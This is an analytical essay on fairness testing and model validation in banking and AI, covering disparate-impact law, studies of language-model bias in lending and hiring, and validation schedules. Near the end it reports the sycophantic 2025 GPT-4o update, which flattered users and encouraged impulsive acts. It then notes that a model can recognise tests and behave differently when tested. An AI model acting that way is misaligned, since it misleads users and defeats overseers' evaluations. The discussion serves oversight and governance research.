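Even companies that test may do so mainly for show. In *Working Law* (2016), a study of American employment discrimination law, the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that vague laws leave employers to work out what compliance means. Employers respond by creating policies, offices and grievance procedures that look like compliance, though only some of these reduce discrimination. As they become common, judges start to treat their existence as evidence that an employer behaves fairly, without asking whether they work. Employers therefore help to determine what the law requires of them.

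A good testing programme and a symbolic one may both produce extensive records, so the records alone are weak evidence of a programme's quality. Better indicators are whether the tests ever lead to changes in a model and whether anyone in authority checks more than the paperwork.

Much in the interviews fits Edelman's account. When a lender wants to use a model with a disparate impact, it often prepares a "business justification" for regulators, listing the variables, the test results, any alternatives it found and its reasons for rejecting them. An engineer and former regulator said that many lenders wanted a "credible performance" of a search for alternatives. One lender often did not test its ordinary credit models because it was confident that it could defend them as normal practice. Much like the judges Edelman described, examiners had generally treated familiar procedures as good enough,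 accepting drop-one analysis and the strict separation of builders from testers.

The same interviews also contain evidence that is harder to dismiss as show. Some lenders searched thousands of models, which costs money and produces alternatives that are awkward to reject. The arguments over tiny losses of accuracy would also make little sense if everyone knew the fairness tests could never affect a decision. Supervision seems to have ensured that lenders had a team, ran tests and kept records, but the quality of the work depended largely on the lender.

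Edelman's theory fits New York less well, because most employers there have not produced even a symbol of compliance. A symbolic programme takes some effort, and a company has little reason to make that effort unless somebody is likely to check. The theory better describes the city's treatment of the audits that employers did publish, which it reviewed and almost always found acceptable. Companies that take their AI governance from a voluntary framework are closer to New York's employers than to the banks, since nobody will inspect them either.

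### The end of the effects test

The federal government has since withdrawn much of the pressure the interviewees described, starting with supervision. Early in 2025, the CFPB announced in a memo that it would not pursue bias in lending on statistical evidence alone. Black and colleagues note that this effectively ended the agency's disparate-impact reviews.

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which called disparate impact liability unconstitutional and told agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. Although an executive order cannot repeal ECOA, it can direct the agencies that employ the examiners. The OCC removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

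The CFPB changed Regulation B a year later, five days after the bank regulators loosened their guidance on model risk. Since 1977 the regulation had said that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit like the one the Supreme Court had developed for employment. Under the new text, in force since 21 July 2026, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or harm a protected group. Lenders therefore still have a reason to keep their red and yellow lists, but federal rules give them much less reason to compare approval rates or search for alternatives.

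The CFPB's main argument is that the old test conflicted with the wording of the statute. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group helping to challenge the rule in court, responds in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that regulators and courts had read ECOA to cover disparate impact for 50 years, under both parties. It adds that Congress amended the act several times without objecting to that reading. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, reasoning that a discrimination law covers them if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives. The main question is whether ECOA's text refers to consequences. ECOA bars discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and NCLC argues that the Court has read similar words in employment law as covering effects. But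 the 2015 decision relied on the Fair Housing Act's ban on actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and ECOA has no such phrase.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims, though lower courts have generally accepted them. Judges will have to settle the question themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

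The rule leaves other laws in place. Borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages and home-equity loans under the Fair Housing Act, even though the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation. Borrowers with credit cards, car loans and personal loans depend on state law. NCLC counts California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator wrote to remind lenders that disparate impact may still be unlawful there, and Maryland strengthened its housing law in May.

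A national lender that stopped testing would therefore take a considerable legal risk. But much of that risk now comes from lawsuits, which worried the interviewees less than examinations did. If the interviewees described their employers accurately, lenders may cut testing more than would be expected under the remaining laws. Nobody has yet published data on whether they have.

The two lawsuits against the CFPB could restore the old rule. In the earlier one, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the other plaintiffs argue that the new rule contradicts the statute, that the CFPB gave the public only 32 days to comment and answered the comments inadequately, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending. In the October suit, as Rouzer reports, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association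 of community development groups also challenge the CFPB's changes to two other protections, including one against discouraging people from applying for credit. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing, and by early December there was no sign of a ruling in either case.

### Colorado drops its anti-discrimination duties

Colorado came closer than most states to requiring something like a fair-lending programme outside lending. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions about people, including those about jobs and education. Organisations using high-risk systems would have needed a risk management programme, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

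Colorado's AI law never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that focuses on notice, record-keeping and human review.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new duties, which start on 1 January 2027. Developers must give their customers technical documentation, including a system's known limitations. A company that uses the system to help make decisions such as hiring or lending must tell the people affected. If a decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days, and the person can ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision. These rights may help someone whose income the system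 recorded incorrectly, but they help much less against disparate impact, because one applicant's file won't show that the system rejects a whole group more often.

Colorado's law is broader than California's in some respects. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that it has no exemption for small companies and applies even when a tool only guides or assists a decision, as long as the output is more than a trivial factor. Employers could not avoid it as easily as they could avoid Local Law 144.

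Colorado's detailed rules were still in draft in late October, when technology and banking groups asked the attorney general to reconsider them (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind the office, and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months after the final rules. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected before taking action.

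## Experiments: disparate-impact tests on language models

Federal agencies have mostly stopped asking lenders to compare approval rates between groups, but researchers have begun making similar comparisons with language models. Some of their experiments use familiar decisions, such as whether to approve a mortgage or advance a job applicant, and change only the kind of model that makes the decision. These experiments therefore fairly test the banks' assumption that unfairness shows up as a measurable gap between groups.

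### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the adverse impact ratio:

*adverse impact ratio = protected group's approval rate ÷ comparison group's approval rate*

Suppose a bank's card model approves 70 per cent of white applicants and 52 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black approval rate to the white rate is 52 ÷ 70, or 0.74. Analysts often treat a ratio below 0.80, the four-fifths threshold, as a warning.

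Some models produce a score and leave the cutoff to someone else. For these, analysts can use the standardised mean difference:

*standardised mean difference = (comparison group's average score − protected group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores*

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread, and dividing by it makes the result independent of the scale. If the two groups average 680 and 652 and the standard deviation is 60, the difference is 0.47 standard deviations.

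The same difference in scores can pass or fail the four-fifths test depending on how strict the lender is. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread and averages 0.47 standard deviations apart, a lender that approves 70 per cent of the comparison group approves about 52 per cent of the protected group, as in the card example. A lenient lender that approves 95 per cent of the comparison group approves about 88 per cent of the protected group. Its ratio of 0.93 passes the test, although it turns down the protected group more than twice as often (12 per cent against 5 per cent). A strict lender that approves 30 per cent of the comparison group approves about 16 per cent of the protected group, and its ratio of just over half fails.

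After finding a ratio of 0.74, the bank would look for a less discriminatory alternative. Say it trains several versions of the card model and finds one that approves 69 per cent of white applicants and 57 per cent of Black applicants, which raises the ratio to 0.83. For every 1,000 applicants in each group, 50 more Black applicants and ten fewer white applicants get a card than before.

The new model is slightly less accurate, with its AUC (area under the curve) falling from 0.780 to 0.772. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

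Whether a loss of 0.008 is acceptable depends on the standard. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on unfair and deceptive practices, lists three that lenders use. An alternative may qualify if it performs within one or two percentage points of the original, falls within the original's margin of statistical error, or still beats an earlier model the lender used. The new card model meets the first standard but might fail the second. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) had records of about 79,000 loans and could estimate its model's AUC to within about 0.004. With that much data, a bank could say that the loss of 0.008 was real. A smaller lender might be unable to tell the two models apart, and would then have less reason to reject the fairer one.

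Courts have accepted that a less discriminatory practice may involve some administrative cost, according to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), but a plaintiff who proposes an alternative has to show that it exists. Such alternatives often do exist. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites research on "model multiplicity", the finding that many models can usually do the same job equally accurately, some with less disparate impact than others.

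### The four-fifths line

The 0.80 threshold comes from hiring, and lenders use it only as a convention. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their guidelines on employee selection. Under these guidelines, the agencies "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024).

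The guidelines also allow exceptions in both directions. An employer that hires four of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.75, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1, so the ratio means very little. A lender that approves 70 per cent of 100,000 white applicants and 60 per cent of 100,000 Black applicants passes with a ratio of 0.86, but chance could not plausibly explain a difference of 10,000 loans. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

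The guidelines may soon be rescinded. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopted an unconstitutional reading of employment law. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring rules. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out.

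### Four models and 8,373 mortgage applications

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small open models real American mortgage applications from 2023. They chose applications that lenders had denied, from neighbourhoods with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. They made a second version of each with the same income, debts and loan, but the details of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The two neighbourhoods had similar incomes relative to the area. This produced 8,373 matched pairs across five states.

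Each model had to approve or deny the application and choose from nine standard reasons for any denial. The prompt did not mention the applicant's race but did include the percentage of minority residents in the neighbourhood. The researchers looked at the pairs in which a model approved one version and denied the other. If the neighbourhood made no difference, each version should have received about half of those denials.

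Three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The table gives the gap in denial rates in percentage points, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group, with and without instructions meant to prevent bias.

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
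| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

The largest gap was 20.6 points, in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 per cent of applications when they appeared to come from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0 per cent of the same applications when they appeared to come from white ones. The approval rates give an adverse impact ratio of 0.69. Qwen also had a statistically significant gap for Black neighbourhoods in New York, but its ratio works out at 0.83, so a lender that applied only the four-fifths rule would have missed it.

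No instruction worked for every model. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood roughly halved its gap, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner widened it. A milder instruction to decide fairly and comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act increased Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

Lenders already have a better remedy, which is to remove the variable. The two versions of each application differed only in two neighbourhood fields, and the researchers had set the models to give the same answer to identical prompts, so removing those fields would have eliminated the gap in this experiment. A fair-lending team would probably have kept the minority percentage out of an underwriting model from the start. In practice, though, an address, employer or surname elsewhere in the file might carry similar information, and a language model can use all of them.

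The models also gave different reasons for denying the same applicant when the neighbourhood changed. Mistral had shown almost no bias in its decisions, but when it denied both versions of a New York application, it cited an average of 3.5 reasons for the Hispanic neighbourhood and 2.6 for the white one. It chose "Other" for 51.3 per cent of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7 per cent of the white-neighbourhood ones. "Other" gives an applicant little to act on, and Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons. The finance model, a version of Llama with extra training on financial text, cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, even though the prompt contained no credit history.

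Instructions to be fair sometimes made these reasons worse. Without such instructions, models cited "Other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group, and with the milder instruction they did so in 35. A lender that tested only approval rates would have missed this change.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. The prompts left out credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would have with a full file. They also used a chat format that the models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the anti-bias instructions. All four models are tiny by current standards, and a lender would be more likely to use a larger one. The two neighbourhoods in a pair could also differ slightly in income, so race may not explain the whole gap.

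Matched pairs also measure something different from the card example. They test whether a model treats the same applicant differently when one detail changes, which is closer to a test for disparate treatment. A model could pass and still have a disparate impact, because real groups of applicants differ in income, savings and debt. To measure disparate impact, researchers would need to run the model on a representative pool of applicants, including those whom lenders approved.

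### AgentFairBench and the problem of noise

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) used names instead of neighbourhoods. They wrote fictional profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, and made six versions of each, with names that suggested a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Three of Anthropic's Claude models and Llama-3.1-8B made 7,909 decisions about these profiles.

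Unlike a conventional credit model, a language model often gives the same application different scores on different runs, so researchers have to separate gaps between groups from this ordinary variation. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two runs on the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity.

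They later realised that most of the apparent effect of the names came from comparing the spread of six scores with the spread of two. The highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart, on average, than two random numbers are. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected spread is 2.53 standard deviations for six scores and 1.13 for two, a ratio of about 2.25 even when the names have no effect. In the full data, 32 of 40 test conditions exceeded the noise when six scores were compared with two, but only 10 did when six were compared with six.

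The remaining effects were small. In four of the 34 conditions in the main analysis, all in hiring, the model ranked the groups in a consistent order. Names suggesting white men had the lowest average score in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no consistent order in lending or medical triage, where the model decides how urgently a patient needs care.

The adverse impact ratio fell below 0.80 in only one condition. Claude Sonnet advanced 24 of 48 candidates with white male names (50.0 per cent) and 31 of 48 with Black female names (64.6 per cent), a ratio of 0.77. Each group of 48 consisted of 24 profiles run twice. If the model had advanced one more candidate with a white male name, the ratio would have been 0.81. The 1978 guidelines made an exception for results like this, which rest on small numbers.

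Although the benchmark's name refers to agents, the models tested so far made each decision in a single response and used no tools. Some prompts included instructions to reason step by step or to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. The gaps did not grow steadily as the prompts became more elaborate.

Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies. It had the largest gaps on the mortgage applications, but AgentFairBench found no consistent effect in its lending decisions. A stated percentage of minority residents may influence the model more than a name does. The lending test also had only 12 profiles, too few to detect a modest gap. Either way, a bank can't rely on someone else's result and needs to test the model it plans to use on the bank's own task.

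### When fairness measures conflict

A low adverse impact ratio may reflect real differences in credit risk, so analysts sometimes compare default rates instead. These can also mislead, because they can differ between groups even when a lender applies the same rule to everyone and estimates every risk correctly. If a lender approves everyone with less than a 10 per cent chance of default, the approved applicants in one group might average 2 per cent and those in another 8 per cent.

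Coots and colleagues reasoned that if an online lender sets interest rates to match risk, its loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. They found that loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent a year, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent. Loans to women earned 9.1 per cent and loans to men 8.3 per cent. By this measure, the lender charged Black borrowers and men too little for their risk, and women too much.

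The likely cause was an underwriting model that did not use race or sex, as the law requires. The researchers rebuilt the model from the lender's data because the lender withheld its risk scores. Their version underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. Adding race and sex corrected both errors, but it would also have reduced the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points.

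This lender could therefore have improved one measure of fairness by making another worse. An analyst who saw a low approval ratio might have recommended approving more Black applicants. An analyst who looked at profit would have concluded that the lender was already giving Black borrowers a good deal. A lawyer would have ruled out the more accurate model because it used race. The study covers loans from one lender, with race estimated mostly from names, and the profit data leave out people whom the lender wrongly refused. But a company that tests a language model for fairness will also have to choose between measures, and its choice may determine the result.

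### What the test needs

To compare outcomes between groups, an analyst needs a defined decision, a clearly favourable outcome, identifiable groups, and a feasible alternative to the current system. Lending and hiring usually have all four.

| Use of AI | Decision | Favourable outcome | Groups | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Approve or deny | Approval or a lower rate | Recorded for mortgages, otherwise estimated | A different model or fewer inputs |
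| Hiring | Advance or reject | Advancing | Often on record | A different selection method |
| Open conversation | Often none | Depends on the request | Usually unknown | Possible, but hard to compare |
| Several agents | Spread over many steps | The final approval | As in lending or hiring | A change to the whole process |
| Misuse that harms everyone | Help or refuse | Refusal | Irrelevant | Stronger safeguards |

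Even in lending, using a language model makes it harder to find a less discriminatory alternative. A bank can retrain its own card model as often as it likes, but a bank that rents a language model can usually change only the prompt, the information it supplies or the vendor.

### Open-ended answers

When two people ask a chatbot how to negotiate a pay rise, there is no approval or denial to compare. One may get a longer answer and the other a blunter one, and it isn't obvious which answer is better. The developer also seldom knows which groups its users belong to. Sometimes the answers should differ. For example, a woman who asks about the symptoms of a heart attack may need different information from a man.

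Matched pairs of prompts avoid much of this because the researcher decides which group each prompt mentions. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) applies them to advice and uses automated measures of language to test how the answers vary with the user's identity once the model has agreed to help. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol whose developers fixed its rules in advance, lets only one detail differ between two prompts and requires each version to read naturally on its own.

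*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that the approach can work for open-ended output. In research at Meta, the team collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. They compared the answers using a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score an answer's quality. Comparing the wording alone would not have been enough, since two answers can give the same advice in different words.

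The reward model was also biased, giving the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. To get round this, Demir and colleagues take the answer to the man's prompt, change its wording to refer to a woman, and score it under the woman's prompt. They compare that score with the one for the original answer to the woman's prompt. Both scores contain the same bias from the prompt, so a gap between them should come from the answers. They repeat the comparison in the other direction, and during training they penalise the model by the square of the average gap.

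The researchers found that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for better answers, improved overall quality but widened the differences between groups. Their own methods narrowed the differences without reducing overall quality, and the models still adapted their answers when race or gender was relevant.

The experiment makes up for most of what open conversation lacks by using a score in place of a favourable outcome, naming a group in the prompt, and using a retrained model as the alternative. The score is the weakest of these substitutes. A bank eventually finds out who repaid and can check its model against the result, but a chatbot developer has no equivalent record of which answers served people well. If the reward model scores condescending answers as highly as respectful ones, the test will find no gap. The penalty would also shrink if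 the better answer got worse, so developers need to check overall quality as well, as Demir and colleagues did. Users rarely state their race, but a model may infer it from dialect or earlier conversations, which a test with race stated in the prompt could miss.

### Agents that each pass their own test

Banks are starting to divide decisions such as loan approvals among several agents, each with its own checks. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, Santander researchers de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) show how those checks can fail to protect applicants. They describe two equally creditworthy groups, one with shorter credit histories. Each agent subtracts points when it is unsure of an applicant's risk.

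In a hypothetical example, true creditworthiness follows the same bell curve among people with long and short credit histories, with an average of 600 and a standard deviation of 50. An agent subtracts 10 points from people with long histories and 30 from people with short ones, then approves anyone who still has at least 580. It approves about 58 per cent of people with long histories and 42 per cent of those with short ones. The agent would always pass a test that checked only whether two applicants with the same final score got the same decision.

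This result proves less about agents than the paper's title suggests, because a single agent would produce the same gap. The fault is in checking only for consistency, since an ordinary comparison of approval rates would find the gap.

Suppose an applicant has to get past three agents in turn, and at each step the protected group's pass rate is 90 per cent of the comparison group's. Each agent's adverse impact ratio is 0.9, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But the ratios multiply, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below the threshold.

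The 1978 guidelines addressed this by having employers begin with the "bottom line", the result of the whole selection process, and examine the individual steps if it showed adverse impact. A bank can do the same with agents if it records every application from start to finish, including those an early agent discarded. This is harder when agents choose their own steps, because two applicants may not go through the same process. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues want banks to monitor outcomes across all their agents and reduce the agents' authority when the results drift. They present this idea as a research plan and have tested parts of it only in simulations.

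### Harm that falls on everyone

Comparing groups is of little use against misuse. A model that will help anyone break into a hospital's computers helps every group at the same rate, so its adverse impact ratio is 1. The patients harmed may also come from every group, but spreading the harm evenly would not make the attack acceptable, nor would it alone make an alternative model better.

Group tests can still find faults in the safeguards. A filter might block a harmless question about one religion and allow the same question about another. *Qistas* includes tests for this, but only with requests that are legitimate in both versions and that a model would readily answer if they mentioned no group. A model that refused nothing could therefore pass these tests. To find out whether a model resists misuse, the developer has to give it dangerous requests and count how often it helps.

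## Records of deployed systems: does a validated model stay as it was tested?

A test for bias or misuse is only useful if the deployed system behaves like the one that passed. Critics of bank methods often argue that validators take this for granted. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) claims that banks' frameworks assume "static, well-specified algorithms" and one-time validation, and that generative AI breaks both assumptions by learning continuously.

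Like Sharma's version of the argument, this makes the bank approach sound more static than it was. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted bank staff to keep repeating many of the original tests after a model went into use, because products, customers and markets change. Most language models, meanwhile, don't learn from their users. The network stays the same until the developer releases a new version, though the software around it may store notes from earlier conversations. Kurshan and colleagues have a better case about what banks do in practice, which is often still to review models manually at fixed intervals.

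Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, make the criticism more carefully. They argue that the regulators assumed, mostly without saying so, that a validated model's output stays stable between reviews. The bank approach can therefore handle a model that changes, as long as it changes slowly enough for reviewers to keep up, has a stated purpose, and behaves in use as it did in testing.

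### Validation cycles and release dates

Validation schedules are measured in years. ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, surveyed model risk professionals shortly before the regulators replaced SR 11-7. About three in four said their institutions fully validated their highest-risk models at least every two years. More than three-quarters of institutions also reviewed those models more lightly each year. RMA (2024), an association of bank risk managers, had earlier asked 100 senior risk leaders about their less risky models too.

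AI developers release or update models every few weeks or months. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in about a year, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of an update that went wrong.

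| Event | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Full validation of a bank's highest-risk models | At least every two years, at about three in four institutions | ProSight |
| Full validation of moderate-risk models | Every three years, at just over half of banks | RMA |
| Full validation of low-risk models | Every five years, at just over half of banks | RMA |
| Major update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Five in about a year | OpenAI |
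| New model from Google DeepMind | Four in seven weeks | Artificial Analysis |

The comparison makes banks look slower than they are. The two-year interval applies to a model that hasn't changed much, and SR 11-7 called for validation whenever a model changed materially. A new Google model also doesn't affect a bank that keeps using an old one, at least until Google withdraws the old one. The GPT-4o updates are closer to the problem validators face, because the product's behaviour changed under the same name.

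A bank that treated each of those updates as material would have to validate the same product about ten times in two years. Few banks have the staff for that. RMA found that banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people validating models and wanted 18 more. Almost a third of banks have partly automated their tests of generative AI, according to Risk.net's *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*. One method uses a language model to judge another model's answers, though few lenders let it approve a system on its own.

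Banks could also save effort by validating only the important updates, but they would have to know which updates are important. In April 2025, OpenAI expected an update to GPT-4o to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance, but began withdrawing it within days.

The bank practice closest to this problem is change control, the rules on who may alter a model's code and how the bank logs each change. It would catch an unannounced change inside the bank, but not one on a vendor's computers unless the vendor reports it. Aldridge and Krawciw imagine a hedge fund that trades on news and rents a model to turn articles into numbers. If the vendor upgrades that model, the fund's returns could shift without setting off an alert, because no single part of the system has broken.

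Regular monitoring has a better chance of catching such a change. A bank can send a rented model the same few hundred prompts every day, running each one several times because answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, and look for a shift. A bank can also build on a dated version of a model, which many developers offer to business customers, and validate the next version before switching. This roughly restores the old arrangement until the developer retires that version.

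Some banks are already moving away from fixed validation schedules. In ProSight's survey, nearly one in three institutions had none for their lowest-risk models, which suggests that they prefer to wait until a model changes before validating it again. This suits AI rented from a vendor better than a two-year cycle does, provided that the bank finds out about the changes.

### Model, software and service

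A bank has to decide how to classify an AI system before it can decide who should check it. Michael Hsu was acting head of the OCC from May 2021 to February 2025, and the agency published its model risk handbook a few months after he took over. In an essay for the London School of Economics' Systemic Risk Centre (2025), he argued that banks could make a serious mistake by treating AI as just another model.

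Banks have separate procedures for models, software and services. Model risk managers check calculations, IT departments control how staff build and change software, and vendor managers oversee what the bank buys. ChatGPT falls under all three because it calculates an output from an input, as a model does, can write code and carry out tasks, as software does, and is bought from another company. A bank that validated it only as a model would ignore what it can do to other systems and how far the bank depends on its supplier. Hsu thinks even applying all three could be a mistake if none of them deals with what is new about AI, such as attackers' ability to hide instructions in a document the system reads.

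Before the 2008 crisis, banks and regulators treated all AAA-rated securities as low risk, whether they were ordinary corporate bonds or repackaged mortgage debt. Hsu calls this kind of mistake a category error. The label was convenient for everyone and hid how much risk was building up. Hsu worries that "close enough" could become a similarly convenient label for AI.

Hsu describes three options for banks. A bank can "shoehorn" AI into its existing procedures, perhaps with a committee to coordinate them. It can start with each use of AI and combine whichever procedures apply. A vendor's coding assistant would then go through software and vendor checks but not model validation, while a document-search system the bank built itself would go through model and software checks. Or the bank can write a separate framework for AI that borrows from its model, software and vendor procedures. Hsu distrusts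 the first option but doesn't choose between the others, because banks differ too much and the technology is still changing. He also thinks banks may soon take a greater risk by adopting AI too slowly than by adopting it too fast.

Hsu is more convincing about categories than about validation. He says standard validation techniques cannot work on generative AI, and compares validation and AI evaluations to baseball and golf, which both involve hitting a ball with a stick but require different skills. But he gives no evidence from banks that tried validation and failed. For years, validators have used some of the practices he recommends, including risk ratings and comparison with a second model. The 2011 guidance also covered vendors' models and the computer systems around a model, so the boundaries between the three procedures were never as firm as he suggests.

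Banks' treatment of Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, supports his point about categories. Most banks classified Copilot and similar tools as productivity software, which let them skip independent validation, according to a 2026 Risk.net commentary, *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated much the same technology by default. An AI head at another large bank scoffed at the idea, telling Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model", meaning the general-purpose model underneath such tools.

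Banks usually handle a tool with many purposes by validating one use and forbidding the rest. Suppose a bank approves an assistant for drafting emails, and a loan officer pastes in a credit application and asks whether to approve it. The officer is now using the assistant to do the card model's job without the card model's validation. SR 11-7 would have required someone to check that the new use was valid. The Federal Reserve still advises extra analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, but its 2026 guidance excludes generative AI.

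A limit on use makes the loan officer's request a clear breach, but somebody still has to notice it. In a Risk.net study, only one bank, a specialist European lender, kept and reviewed a complete record of what staff asked its generative AI and what it answered, according to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*. About half the banks kept logs mainly for audits or for investigating problems afterwards. A bank that keeps no logs relies on staff to obey its limits on use, unless it also has filters that block forbidden requests.

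### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, and it not only flattered users but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update, including some of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. Users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who talked to the model felt that it was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

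In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial may have done harm in combination. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Under SR 11-7, bank validators would also have tested the original and the adjusted model against real outcomes before letting one replace the other. OpenAI ran a similar comparison in its A/B test, and the new version did better. A validator who accepted users' approval as the measure of success would have passed the new version too.

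The Federal Reserve and OCC gave a reason to distrust that measure. They warned that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and told banks to seek criticism from outside the business as well. They had in mind managers whose pay or performance figures depend on a model, but the warning applies equally to someone whose chatbot praises their bad idea.

Effective challenge might also have stopped the release. An independent reviewer with the authority to delay it could have taken the testers' unease seriously and asked for a proper test of sycophancy, though it's far from certain that one would have. JPMorgan's validators had a much more specific objection to the bank's new risk model in 2012 and approved it anyway. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. If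 it keeps that promise, its testers will have more of the influence that bank regulators wanted validators to have.

Monitoring was the control that worked. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. A yearly review would have made no difference. OpenAI also had the previous version ready, much as regulators once wanted banks to have a fallback in case a vendor withdrew a model.

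Late on Sunday, before replacing the model, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. A bank that logged only the model's version number would have missed that change, so change control for a language model has to cover its instructions, and probably its tools and documents as well.

### When a model can recognise a test

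OpenAI could fix part of the GPT-4o problem by adding a test for sycophancy, but a new test helps less if a model can recognise it and behaves differently as a result. A credit-scoring formula gives an applicant the same score in a validator's office as in a branch. But a language model is tested with text, which may contain clues that it is a test, such as an implausibly neat dilemma or a question in the format of a well-known exam.

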